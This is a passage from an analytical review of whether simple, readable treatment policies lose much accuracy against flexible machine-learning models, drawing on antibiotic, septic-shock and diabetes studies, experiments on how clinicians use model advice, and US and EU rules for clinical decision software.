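The researchers also tried random forests and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Neither significantly improved the predictions or the resulting policies on validation data, so the final analysis uses only logistic regression. This is the study's most direct evidence on how much performance is lost by using simple models, and it suggests the loss is small. But the researchers report no figures for the flexible models, so readers can't tell how large a difference the validation could have detected.

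On the test set, the three approaches performed almost identically. The paper compares them with doctors at two levels of second-line use, one close to the doctors' own and one near zero:

| Policy | Inappropriate therapy | Second-line use |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| *Second-line use no higher than doctors'* | | |
| Thresholding | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| Expected reward maximization | 9.0% | 28.2% |
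| Direct training | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Earlier method by Yelin and colleagues | 10.6% | 33.6% |
| *Second-line use near zero* | | |
| Thresholding | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Expected reward maximization | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Direct training | 10.7% | 0.9% |

At similar second-line use, the learned policies cut inappropriate therapy by about a quarter compared with doctors. At the other setting, they nearly eliminated second-line drugs and still chose inappropriate therapy less often than doctors did. Direct training had an advantage in the researchers' simulation, but not here. A difference of 0.1 percentage points between two approaches is about four of the 3,941 specimens, and the tables include no confidence intervals.

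### Nitrofurantoin for everyone

The paper does not compare the learned policies with giving everyone nitrofurantoin, but the resistance rates in the test set make this comparison possible. Of the specimens from 2014 to 2016, 11.0% were resistant to nitrofurantoin, 19.6% to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, 6.4% to ciprofloxacin and 6.5% to levofloxacin. Giving everyone nitrofurantoin would therefore have had an inappropriate therapy rate of 11.0% with no second-line use. The learned policies reached 10.7% to 10.9% while giving second-line drugs to about 1% of patients. The best of them had about 12 fewer inappropriate treatments among 3,941 specimens than nitrofurantoin for everyone would have had.

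For policies with higher second-line use, the natural baseline is a random mix of nitrofurantoin and ciprofloxacin, which shows what a given amount of second-line prescribing achieves when patient features play no part. The failure rate is 11.0% with nitrofurantoin alone and 6.4% with ciprofloxacin alone, so each percentage point of patients moved to ciprofloxacin lowers the rate by 0.046 points. With 30% of patients on ciprofloxacin, the rate is 11.0 − 30 × 0.046, or about 9.6%.

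When the mix is matched to each policy's second-line use, its failure rate is 9.5%, compared with 8.9% for thresholding, 9.7% compared with 9.0% for expected reward maximization, and 9.6% compared with 8.9% for direct training. Patient features therefore account for only 0.6 to 0.7 points of the three-point improvement over doctors, or about 23 to 28 specimens in the test set.

Its source becomes clear from different ways of distributing the drugs at about the doctors' level of second-line use:

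| How patients get their drugs | Inappropriate therapy |
|---|---|
| The doctors' prescriptions, reshuffled at random | 12.2% |
| The doctors' actual choices | 11.9% |
| Yelin and colleagues' method | 10.6% |
| Random mix of nitrofurantoin and ciprofloxacin | 9.5% |
| Thresholding | 8.9% |

The first row multiplies each drug's share of prescriptions by its resistance rate. Doctors did only 0.3 points better than this, so matching drugs to patients prevented few failures. They added far more failures by giving 32.0% of patients trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which failed nearly twice as often as nitrofurantoin. Doctors were already moving away from trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and nitrofurantoin's share of prescriptions had more than doubled since the earlier period, to 34.5%.

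Yelin and colleagues' method also predicts resistance for each patient, but it has to prescribe each drug about as often as doctors did. Under that constraint, using patient features reduced failures by about 1.6 points, because some patients had to get trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and the features helped choose which ones. Yet this policy failed more often than the random mix, which ignores the features but can drop the weaker drug. How much personalization helps, and therefore how much performance a simple model could lose, depends on which constant policies a hospital could adopt instead.

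Nitrofurantoin for everyone is only a benchmark here. Some women can't take it because of allergies, and resistance to it might rise if every patient took it. The calculation also can't show whether the 0.6- or 0.7-point differences are statistically reliable, because a paired confidence interval requires each patient's results under both policies.

Random forests and XGBoost found no useful patterns that the linear models had missed. The small gain over constant policies is therefore more likely due to recorded features that contain little information about which drug will work than to the limits of linear models. A perfect predictor would help some women, because their infections resist nitrofurantoin and respond to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. But if neither type of model can identify these women from their records, a flexible model offers little advantage.

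For the same reason, a short list of features may be enough. Boominathan reports that the thesis policy, which uses fewer than 20 features, cut inappropriate therapy by 20% and broad-spectrum use by nearly 50% compared with doctors, after allowing for several practical limits on treatment. If the doctors' rates were the same as in the paper, the policy would have about 9.5% inappropriate therapy at about 17% second-line use. The random mix has 10.2% inappropriate therapy at that level of second-line use, so the short policy would improve on it by 0.7 points, as much as the full models do.

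### Boosted trees for emergency patients

In another study of urinary infections, Howard and colleagues used only flexible models. They trained 15 XGBoost models on records from a third Boston hospital, one for each of 13 antibiotics and two for the risks of harm. Their earlier work had used logistic regression for 12 of the 13 antibiotics, and they switched to capture more nonlinear relationships. They don't report a direct comparison of the two methods, so the article doesn't show whether switching helped.

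The AUCs were mostly between 0.65 and 0.80, higher than in the study by Boominathan and colleagues. The difference may be due mostly to the patients rather than the choice of model. These patients include men, older people and many with long hospital histories, and previous admissions and treatments were among the strongest predictors. Resistance is probably easier to predict in such a group than in otherwise healthy women with uncomplicated infections.

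The researchers then simulated the algorithm's choices for 336 emergency patients. It picked a drug that worked against the bacteria in 83.6% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the doctors. The difference of about four points has a 95% interval from −2.0 to 10.3, so it could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer in the type of drug, with the algorithm picking a drug that both worked and was in the World Health Organization's Access category in 75.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the doctors. The Access category contains antibiotics that the organization wants doctors to prefer, mostly narrow-spectrum ones.

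Here too, the susceptibility rates in the cohort table make it possible to add constant policies:

| Policy | Drug works | Works and is in the Access category | Works and can be taken by mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 79.5% | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| Algorithm | 83.6% | 75.6% | 69.0% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Gentamicin for everyone | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam for everyone | 94.6% | 0% | 0% |

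In every column, some constant policy does better than the algorithm. Giving everyone gentamicin would beat the algorithm on the measure with the most striking improvement, but gentamicin requires an injection or infusion. Giving everyone nitrofurantoin would leave more than a quarter of patients, some of them severely ill, on a drug that doesn't work. Howard and colleagues suggest excluding nitrofurantoin when doctors suspect that the infection has spread beyond the bladder.

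The algorithm's advantage is in its combination of results. A random mix of the 13 drugs that held working oral treatment at 69.0% could reach at most about 79.6% in the first column, and it would need ciprofloxacin, which isn't an Access drug, for nearly nine patients in ten. Patient information therefore seems to have helped the algorithm, though the four-point difference is only 13 of the 336 patients. Some of that information is how ill the patient is, and a doctor could write a short rule that matches the drug to the severity of the illness.

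### A policy tree for septic shock

In septic shock, an infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it, and may then add vasopressin or epinephrine. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus either drug in 2,415 intensive-care patients. The outcome was death in hospital within 14 days.

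The researchers calculated doubly robust scores and searched for the best policy tree of depth two. They preferred penalized logistic regression to boosted trees for the outcome models because its predictions were better calibrated in small groups of patients. They estimated the value of the policies by fivefold cross-fitting, in which a tree is learned from four fifths of the patients and scored on the remaining fifth, once for each fifth.

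| Policy | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 47.3% |
| Policy tree, scored on its own training data | 27.9% |
| Policy tree, scored on held-out patients | 37.9% |
| One strategy for everyone | 37.0% |

On its training data, the tree appeared to save nine more patients per hundred than the single strategy, but on held-out patients it did slightly worse. If the paper had compared only the tree's training score with doctors' results, the tree would have seemed to prevent about two in five deaths.

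A tree this small can still overfit because the scores are so noisy. Only 338 patients received epinephrine, and if they were spread evenly, the smallest permitted leaf of about 121 patients would contain 17 of them. The study also kept patients whose estimated chance of receiving a treatment was as low as 1%, so a few unexpected survivors can determine which drug a leaf recommends.

The single strategy is not a safe recommendation either. Adding epinephrine was the best option on average, with estimated mortality 9.7 percentage points lower than on norepinephrine alone, but the 95% interval was 19.4 points lower to 0.1 points lower. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 568 patients from another database, estimated mortality was 0.7 points higher with epinephrine added, with an interval extending more than 25 points in each direction. They present the tree as a summary of how effects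 seem to vary and say the results do not support changing first-line treatment.

### Regression against a causal forest in diabetes

*Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity* (Venkatasubramaniam, Mateen and colleagues, 2023) directly compares a simple and a flexible model for choosing between two classes of drug for type 2 diabetes, SGLT2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors. The outcome was HbA1c after six months. HbA1c is a blood measure of average glucose in recent months, and lower is better. Clinical trials often treat 3 mmol/mol as the smallest difference that matters.

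The researchers fitted both models on 1,428 participants from two randomized trials and tested them on 18,741 patients in British primary care. The regression used a smooth curve for each continuous feature and let each feature's effect differ between the two drugs, with penalties to limit overfitting. Its treatment contrast is therefore additive, with one curve per feature. The causal forest estimated the contrast with 5,000 trees.

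They then grouped the primary-care patients by predicted benefit and estimated the actual difference between the drugs in each group, adjusting for differences between the patients who took them. Positive numbers favour SGLT2 inhibitors:

| Predicted benefit of SGLT2 inhibitors (mmol/mol) | Regression: patients | Regression: observed benefit | Forest: patients | Forest: observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
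| 10 or more | 1,173 | 10.7 | 0 | none |
| 5 to 10 | 4,503 | 7.6 | 2,175 | 8.7 |
| 3 to 5 | 3,517 | 5.0 | 8,676 | 6.0 |
| 0 to 3 | 6,128 | 2.3 | 7,838 | 1.1 |
| Below 0 | 3,420 | −0.3 | 52 | −10.3 |

The regression's predictions matched the observed benefits well for most patients, but the causal forest's predictions covered too narrow a range. The forest predicted a benefit of 3 to 5 for nearly half the patients, whose observed benefit averaged 6.0, and it identified no patients with a benefit of 10 or more. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that regression was superior and advise researchers not to rely on causal forests alone.

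However, the two models are nearly equivalent as policies for lowering HbA1c. The forest recommends SGLT2 inhibitors to 99.7% of patients, so its policy is practically constant. The regression recommends DPP-4 inhibitors to 18% of patients according to the article's table, or 13% according to its text. In that group, the observed advantage of DPP-4 inhibitors was only 0.3 mmol/mol, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.3. Giving that group DPP-4 inhibitors would lower average HbA1c across all patients by about 0.05 mmol/mol more than giving everyone SGLT2 inhibitors. The simple model therefore did no worse than the forest here, but its gain is far too small to matter.

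The size of the benefit matters when the better drug has drawbacks, as with second-line antibiotics. Suppose a doctor wants to use SGLT2 inhibitors only for patients who would benefit by at least 5 mmol/mol. The regression selects 30% of patients and the forest 12%, so the forest would miss many who should qualify.

Much of this disadvantage comes from the scale of the forest's predictions rather than from how it ranks patients. With a cut-off of 3, the forest selects 58% of patients, whose observed benefit averages about 6.5. The regression selects 49%, whose observed benefit averages about 7.0. Selecting more patients usually lowers the average, so the two rankings may be almost equally good. Choosing the forest's cut-off from data on the new population could remove most of the disadvantage.

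The range may be narrow partly because the trial participants had milder disease. Their HbA1c averaged 64 mmol/mol before treatment, compared with 72 to 77 in primary care, and starting HbA1c was one of the strongest predictors of the drugs' relative effect. For a patient beyond the range of the training data, a forest can only apply its estimates from the nearest trial participants, while the regression's curves continue in a straight line, which happened to be accurate here. The small training set may also have contributed, because each tree used half of its sample to choose the splits and only the other half to estimate the effects.

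A flexible model can work well on a similar problem when it has more data. *Phenotype-based targeted treatment of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists* (Cardoso, Young and colleagues, 2024) fitted a Bayesian causal forest to 27,319 patients, almost twenty times as many. Its predictions were well calibrated on 19,075 held-out patients. The better drug class also varies more from patient to patient in this problem. The model predicted a benefit above 3 mmol/mol from SGLT2 inhibitors for 17.5% of the development patients and from GLP-1 receptor agonists for 20.3%, so a constant policy would give many people the less effective drug.

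### Nine features and five drug classes

Some of the same researchers later returned to regression for a larger problem. In *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing*, Dennis, Young and colleagues (2025) predict HbA1c after 12 months on SGLT2 inhibitors, GLP-1 receptor agonists, DPP-4 inhibitors, sulfonylureas or thiazolidinediones. The policy recommends the class with the lowest predicted HbA1c. This is a plain indirect approach, but it uses a single model for all five classes.

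The choice can depend on age, sex, duration of diabetes, starting HbA1c, body mass index, kidney function, two cholesterol measurements and a liver enzyme. The model is a linear regression with a ridge penalty. Each of these features except sex enters through a restricted cubic spline with five knots, a smooth curve of joined pieces that is straight at both ends. All nine features interact with the drug class but not with each other, so each class has its own curves. Ethnicity, deprivation, smoking and the number of other diabetes drugs affect only the prognostic part.

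The difference between two classes' predictions consists of eight curves and one number for sex, apart from an adjustment for when the blood test took place. Because the outcome is a continuous measurement rather than a probability, these differences describe the choice completely. A doctor could inspect them, although the splines have more than a hundred coefficients that mean little individually.

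Dennis and colleagues fitted the model to 100,107 drug starts in England. To test it, they matched each patient who had happened to receive the recommended class with a similar patient who had received another. After a year, HbA1c was lower in patients who had received the recommended class, by 5.3 mmol/mol in regions not used to fit the model (95% interval 4.9 to 5.7) and by 5.0 in the most recent two years of data (4.3 to 5.6). The model had predicted almost the same differences.

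Hidden differences between the matched patients could still explain part of this, so the trial data are valuable. In the TriMaster trial, each participant took three of the drug classes in random order, which let researchers observe the same person's response to each. The model predicted an average advantage of 2.3 mmol/mol for the better-ranked drug in each pair, and the observed advantage was 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4). In this trial and two others, the researchers first had to adjust the average prediction for each drug because trial participants responded better than ordinary patients. They had no suitable trial of GLP-1 receptor agonists, the class that the model recommends most often.

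These results support the model's predictions but do not measure how much performance the model loses by being simple. The article does not compare the policy with a more flexible model or with giving everyone the same drug class. Good calibration doesn't measure this loss either, because it describes groups rather than individual patients.

Part of the 5 mmol/mol may come from avoiding one weak drug class. DPP-4 inhibitors made up 39% of the drug starts used for fitting, but the model ranked them first for only 12 of the 212,166 drug starts in the full data set. HbA1c fell by an average of 7.1 mmol/mol after patients started a DPP-4 inhibitor and by 10.7 to 12.4 after they started one of the other classes. Those averages come from different kinds of patients, but they suggest that simply avoiding DPP-4 inhibitors would capture some of the benefit, as dropping trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole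 did in Boston.

The patient's features seem to matter more here than they did for antibiotics. No class ranked first for more than about a third of drug starts, and the recommendations differed sharply by sex. GLP-1 receptor agonists ranked first for 72% of drug starts in women and 9% in men. Sulfonylureas ranked first most often in men, at 42%. A one-question rule that gives women a GLP-1 receptor agonist and men a sulfonylurea would therefore agree with the full model in 54% of cases.

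Disagreement in the other 46% might not do much harm. The best class led every other class by at least 3 mmol/mol, the smallest difference that matters, in only 23.6% of drug starts, so in most cases a patient could get the second-best class and lose less than that. But the one-question rule may choose the third- or fourth-best class. Estimating the rule's value on held-out patients would show how much of the model's benefit doctors could keep by using a rule they can remember.

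Patients who received the recommended class also had fewer heart and kidney complications over five years. This is weak evidence for matching drugs to patients, because SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists protect the heart and kidneys in ways that do not depend on blood glucose. Dennis and colleagues think this protection mainly explains the result.

### Where a richer model clearly won

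A readable policy did perform noticeably worse when it grouped patients too coarsely. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proposal to divide type 2 diabetes into four subtypes, such as "severe insulin-deficient" and "moderate obesity-related". A policy based on these subtypes is easy to state because it recommends just one drug for each.

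An earlier analysis by Dennis and others compared this policy with a regression that used the patients' features directly. The researchers fitted both to one randomized trial and tested them on another trial of the same drugs. Choosing drugs by subtype lowered HbA1c by an additional 1.8 mmol/mol, and choosing them with the regression lowered it by an additional 3.9. The subtype policy therefore lost 2.1 mmol/mol, more than half of the benefit. The regression did not use the measures of insulin secretion and insulin resistance that help define the subtypes.

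Mori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two women who are identical except that one has a body mass index of 30.0 and the other 30.5. The algorithm assigns them to different subtypes, so a policy based on the subtypes could give them different drugs. It also treats everyone within a subtype alike, although some people labelled severely insulin-resistant are not. In one German study, almost a quarter of patients changed subtype within five years of diagnosis.

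The best model in this comparison was a regression, so the result does not show that doctors need forests or neural networks. It also doesn't show that every policy with four groups would lose as much benefit, because the algorithm that produced the subtypes grouped similar patients without using their responses to drugs. A policy tree with four leaves draws its boundaries where the best treatment changes, so it might keep more of the benefit.

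Clear advantages for more flexible models are easier to find in simulations than in real patient data. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues cite a simulation in which a causal forest did much better than separate regressions for each treatment when many features had nonlinear and interacting effects. Forests also beat policy trees in a simulation by Amram and colleagues where the difference in outcomes between treatments was a curved function of patient features. In the breast cancer data, giving everyone the same drug did nearly as well as the best flexible policy, so flexible models had no clear advantage.

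In all the simulations, the best treatment varies widely between patients, depends on their features through curves or interactions, and stands out clearly enough from the noise for a model to learn the pattern. The antibiotic data effectively lack the first property, because the recorded features barely predict who needs a different drug. In the diabetes data, the best drug does vary, but smooth curves for nine features predicted the differences between drugs well. A flexible model is most likely to be worth its loss of readability where personalized policies clearly beat constant ones and a regression's predicted treatment effects are wrong for identifiable groups of patients. Researchers can check both conditions on held-out data before giving up a policy that doctors can read.

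## Does a policy that can be inspected help clinicians decide better?

A readable policy is worth having if reading it helps people make better decisions. A pharmacist might find a mistake in the policy before anyone uses it. A doctor might notice that a recommendation is wrong for her patient. Doctors might also learn when to rely on the policy rather than their own judgement.

Reading a policy helps a doctor only if it makes her more selective about which recommendations she overrides. Suppose exactly one of two drugs works for each patient, and a policy picks it for 90 patients out of 100. If she overrides five of the ten wrong recommendations, five more patients get the drug that works. But if she also overrides ten of the 90 right ones, ten patients no longer get it, and the total falls to 85. Her patients would also do worse if reading the policy made her more sceptical of all recommendations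 equally, because most of them are right.

### Apartment prices and visible coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how people use a linear model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first three, the model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

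In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw two coefficients were best at guessing the predictions. Those who saw eight were worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the result held in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

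Understanding the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two coefficients deviated from the model's predictions about as much as people given the eight-feature black box. Their adjusted estimates were less accurate, on average, than the model's predictions. In the first experiment, the people who saw the coefficients also reported more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but did not follow it more closely.

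The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted a price that was far too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than people with a black box. For a similar apartment with two bathrooms, people who had no model made better estimates than those who had one.

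Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. Two changes to the procedure support this:

- In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they met the model. Visible coefficients then no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.
- In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and with it the researchers found no significant difference between visible and hidden coefficients. For the stranger of the two test apartments, a small disadvantage may have remained.

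Hospital software could ask doctors to choose a drug first and warn them when a patient is unusual, even if the policy isn't readable.

### Finding errors before use

The same coefficients did little to help people judge one apartment at a time, but the researchers used them to find a class of apartments on which the model fails. They saw that the model put a large value on each extra bathroom with everything else held fixed, and designed the odd apartments to exploit this. They write that such an analysis would have been harder with a black box.

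An antibiotic policy allows the same kind of check. In the Boston data, the local resistance rate defaults to zero when a clinic has no earlier specimens. A pharmacist who sees a large weight on that rate can check what the policy recommends for a hypothetical patient from a new clinic. She could run the same test on an opaque policy, but she wouldn't see the weight that prompts it. Readers of the migraine policy could likewise spot the ethnicity indicator left in it.

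These individual successes do not show how many errors a reviewer would miss. The apartment experiments also involved laypeople and a single kind of model. A doctor knows more about infections than most people know about property, so she may notice an unusual patient without a warning.

### Choosing antidepressants with right and wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 people who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose treatments. Each read 17 short descriptions of patients with depression. Five had no recommendation, and the other twelve had one that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Eight of these recommendations were correct and four were incorrect. The researchers had written them all, which let them control the errors.

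Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs she chose. Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had a placebo explanation, which was only a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. A third group came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, and a fourth came with rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

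Without recommendations, clinicians scored 0.357. With them, they scored 0.356. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Correct advice raised the score to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, and incorrect advice significantly lowered it to 0.299. The explanations changed little:

| Explanation | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with incorrect advice | Helpfulness rating of incorrect advice (1 to 5) |
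|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.38 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.36 |
| Four patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.48 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.36 |

Clinicians were least accurate when they received wrong advice with a list of features, which is close to what a doctor would see if software showed her the largest weights of a linear policy. Jacobs and colleagues report that accuracy in this condition was significantly lower than with no advice. It was not significantly lower than with wrong advice and no explanation. The experiment therefore shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but it leaves open whether a list of features made their decisions worse.

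Clinicians had enough information to reject some of the bad advice. In one case, the software showed a ranked list of five drugs for a patient with hypertensive heart disease. Only the top one, venlafaxine, was wrong, because guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients.

Several features of the study probably made the recommendations look less useful than they could be. The researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model, so clinicians couldn't learn from experience which model to trust. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning, a fifth of the sample, chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time. That is close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs, so some of them may not have read the cases carefully. The researchers recruited through social media in August 2019, and clinicians who now use AI every day may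 respond differently.

The trial by Gohil and colleagues showed that simple recommendations can change how doctors prescribe antibiotics in practice. But it measured the effect of the advice as a whole, so it does not show whether readable reasons contributed.

### Ratings and decisions

The antidepressant study also shows why clinicians' ratings are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. Clinicians rated wrong advice as most helpful when it came with the list of features, although the differences in ratings could be due to chance. They also chose worst when given wrong advice with that list. Their confidence in their own choices was about 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. Clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful, but followed them less and chose less accurately.

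The ratings were of some use, since clinicians rated correct advice slightly more helpful than incorrect advice (3.52 compared with 3.40). But a developer who asked only whether doctors liked an explanation could easily pick the wrong one. The interpretability scores that doctors and pharmacists gave the hyperbox policy are the same kind of evidence.

### Readable by design, or tested like a drug?

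The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models designed to be readable. Any explanation simpler than an opaque model must differ from the model in some cases, and a doctor can't tell which ones. Rudin also argued that using a readable model usually loses little accuracy, because simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the features are meaningful.

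The philosopher Alex John London defended the opposite view in the same year. Medicine relies on many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but researchers didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors had good reason to prescribe it before then because they could see that it worked. On this view, a hospital should care much more about whether a policy improves outcomes in careful tests than about whether it is readable.

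The studies of real patients support much of what Rudin says about models. The short tree for spironolactone disagreed with the model it imitated for about one patient in five, and flexible models seldom chose treatments much better than regressions did. Rudin's case is weaker where it relies on readers to catch errors. In the apartment experiments, people missed the model's worst mistakes even though it was readable by design. The antidepressant study is a less direct test, because its explanations described no real model. Rudin could count it as support, since explanations attached to a black box did not help.

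One difficulty for London's view is that clinicians decided no better with the simulated adviser than without it, even though it was far more accurate than they were. A test of the policy alone would have missed this, so validation should test doctors using the policy. In *When is accuracy off-target?* (2021), a letter about the study, the bioethicist Melissa McCradden accepts that explanations may not live up to their ethical promise. But she writes that clinicians must be able to recognize and reject wrong predictions, because even the best systems will sometimes be wrong.

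The comparison with drugs also fails when a policy is moved to another hospital. Aspirin is the same molecule everywhere, but an antibiotic policy depends on local bacteria and on how each clinic keeps its records. Drugs have usually passed randomized trials, while the value of many treatment policies has only been estimated from old records. These estimates can mislead, as the septic-shock tree's training score did. A hospital therefore has a greater need for people who can read and question a policy when it has been tested less rigorously.

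Doctors' decisions are often opaque too. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) try to make them understandable. They use records of Alzheimer's diagnosis to model how clinicians update their beliefs and choose what to do next. A hospital that requires interpretable software could use such a model to examine the clinical practice that the software would replace.

The laboratory results are better evidence of the Boston policy's quality than anything a doctor could learn from its weights. She also couldn't tell from the weights which women's treatment with nitrofurantoin will fail, because the recorded features barely predict it. She can still consider what the record lacks, such as an allergy the patient mentions or her own impression that the patient is very ill. If the policy is readable, she can see which facts it already takes into account and avoid counting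 them twice.

### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, readability affects whether software counts as a medical device. A December 2016 law excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, the fourth of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that fails can still legally reach hospitals, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it as a device, so the developer of an opaque policy may face more regulation.

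The agency's current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state the intended users and patients;
- identify the inputs and explain why they are relevant;
- describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and on which patients;
- show the doctor relevant facts about her patient, including missing or unexpected inputs.

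The 2026 version adds that developers should avoid information overload and put the information most relevant to the decision first. This advice is consistent with the apartment experiments, in which people did worse when they saw eight coefficients than when they saw none.

These recommendations don't require a simple model. At a public FDA briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that even software using a large language model may qualify if it enables independent review. But disclosing the inputs is not enough. One example in the guidance is software that ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. The software lists the patient information it uses, but it doesn't qualify because doctors can't see the full study reports or learn which studies best match their patient. The software in a mammography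 example doesn't qualify partly because doctors can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

Even a readable policy does not meet this FDA criterion if it is used for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because doctors would have too little time to review its reasons. The FDA also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The septic-shock tree is easy to read, but it guides an urgent decision, so it would probably count as a medical device.

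Software that names one specific treatment normally fails the third criterion, which is a further problem for antibiotic policies. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a single antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Often more than one of the four Boston drugs would be appropriate, so it is unclear whether the FDA would extend this discretion to a policy that names only one. A ranked list of the drugs would avoid the question, and both linear scores and predicted probabilities can produce one.

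### The European rules and their dates

In the European Union, a readable policy is still subject to the AI Act. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that the Act classes medical software as high-risk if it meets two conditions: it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and it needs an outside conformity assessment. Articles 13 and 14 set requirements for high-risk systems without prescribing a type of model. Article 13 requires developers to make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system watch for automation bias and override its output.

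These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The final text did not adopt a proposal to move medical devices to another part of the Act, so they remain subject to both the high-risk rules and the existing device regulations. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, have until 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission can limit the Act's duties where the law for a product already contains equivalent ones.

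For the three kinds of policy, the two sets of rules would roughly require the following:

| Policy | US: to meet the fourth criterion | EU: to meet the transparency and oversight duties |
|---|---|---|
| Linear policy | Show the few weight differences that decided between the leading drugs, and any missing inputs | Explain how to read the scores, including which overlapping features a doctor must add together |
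| Short tree | Show the patient's path through the tree and the evidence behind her leaf | State how many patients support each leaf and how well the tree did on held-out data |
| Opaque comparison of outcome models | Show each drug's prediction, the variables that influenced it most and the validation results | Give doctors a way to interpret the predictions, and state where it is unreliable |

The tree needs the least extra work, and a hospital could print it on a card, which would leave no software to regulate. A linear policy with dozens of weights needs a good summary because the full list could overload the doctor. The opaque comparison is the hardest to document because the usual methods for finding influential variables can select features that don't affect the choice of drug.

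If the FDA doubts that doctors can review the recommendations independently, it may ask the developer for usability tests. At the March briefing, the FDA said it had no specific recommendations for these tests. A developer could adapt the antidepressant experiment by showing doctors right and wrong recommendations from the actual policy, with and without its reasons, and counting how often they accept each.
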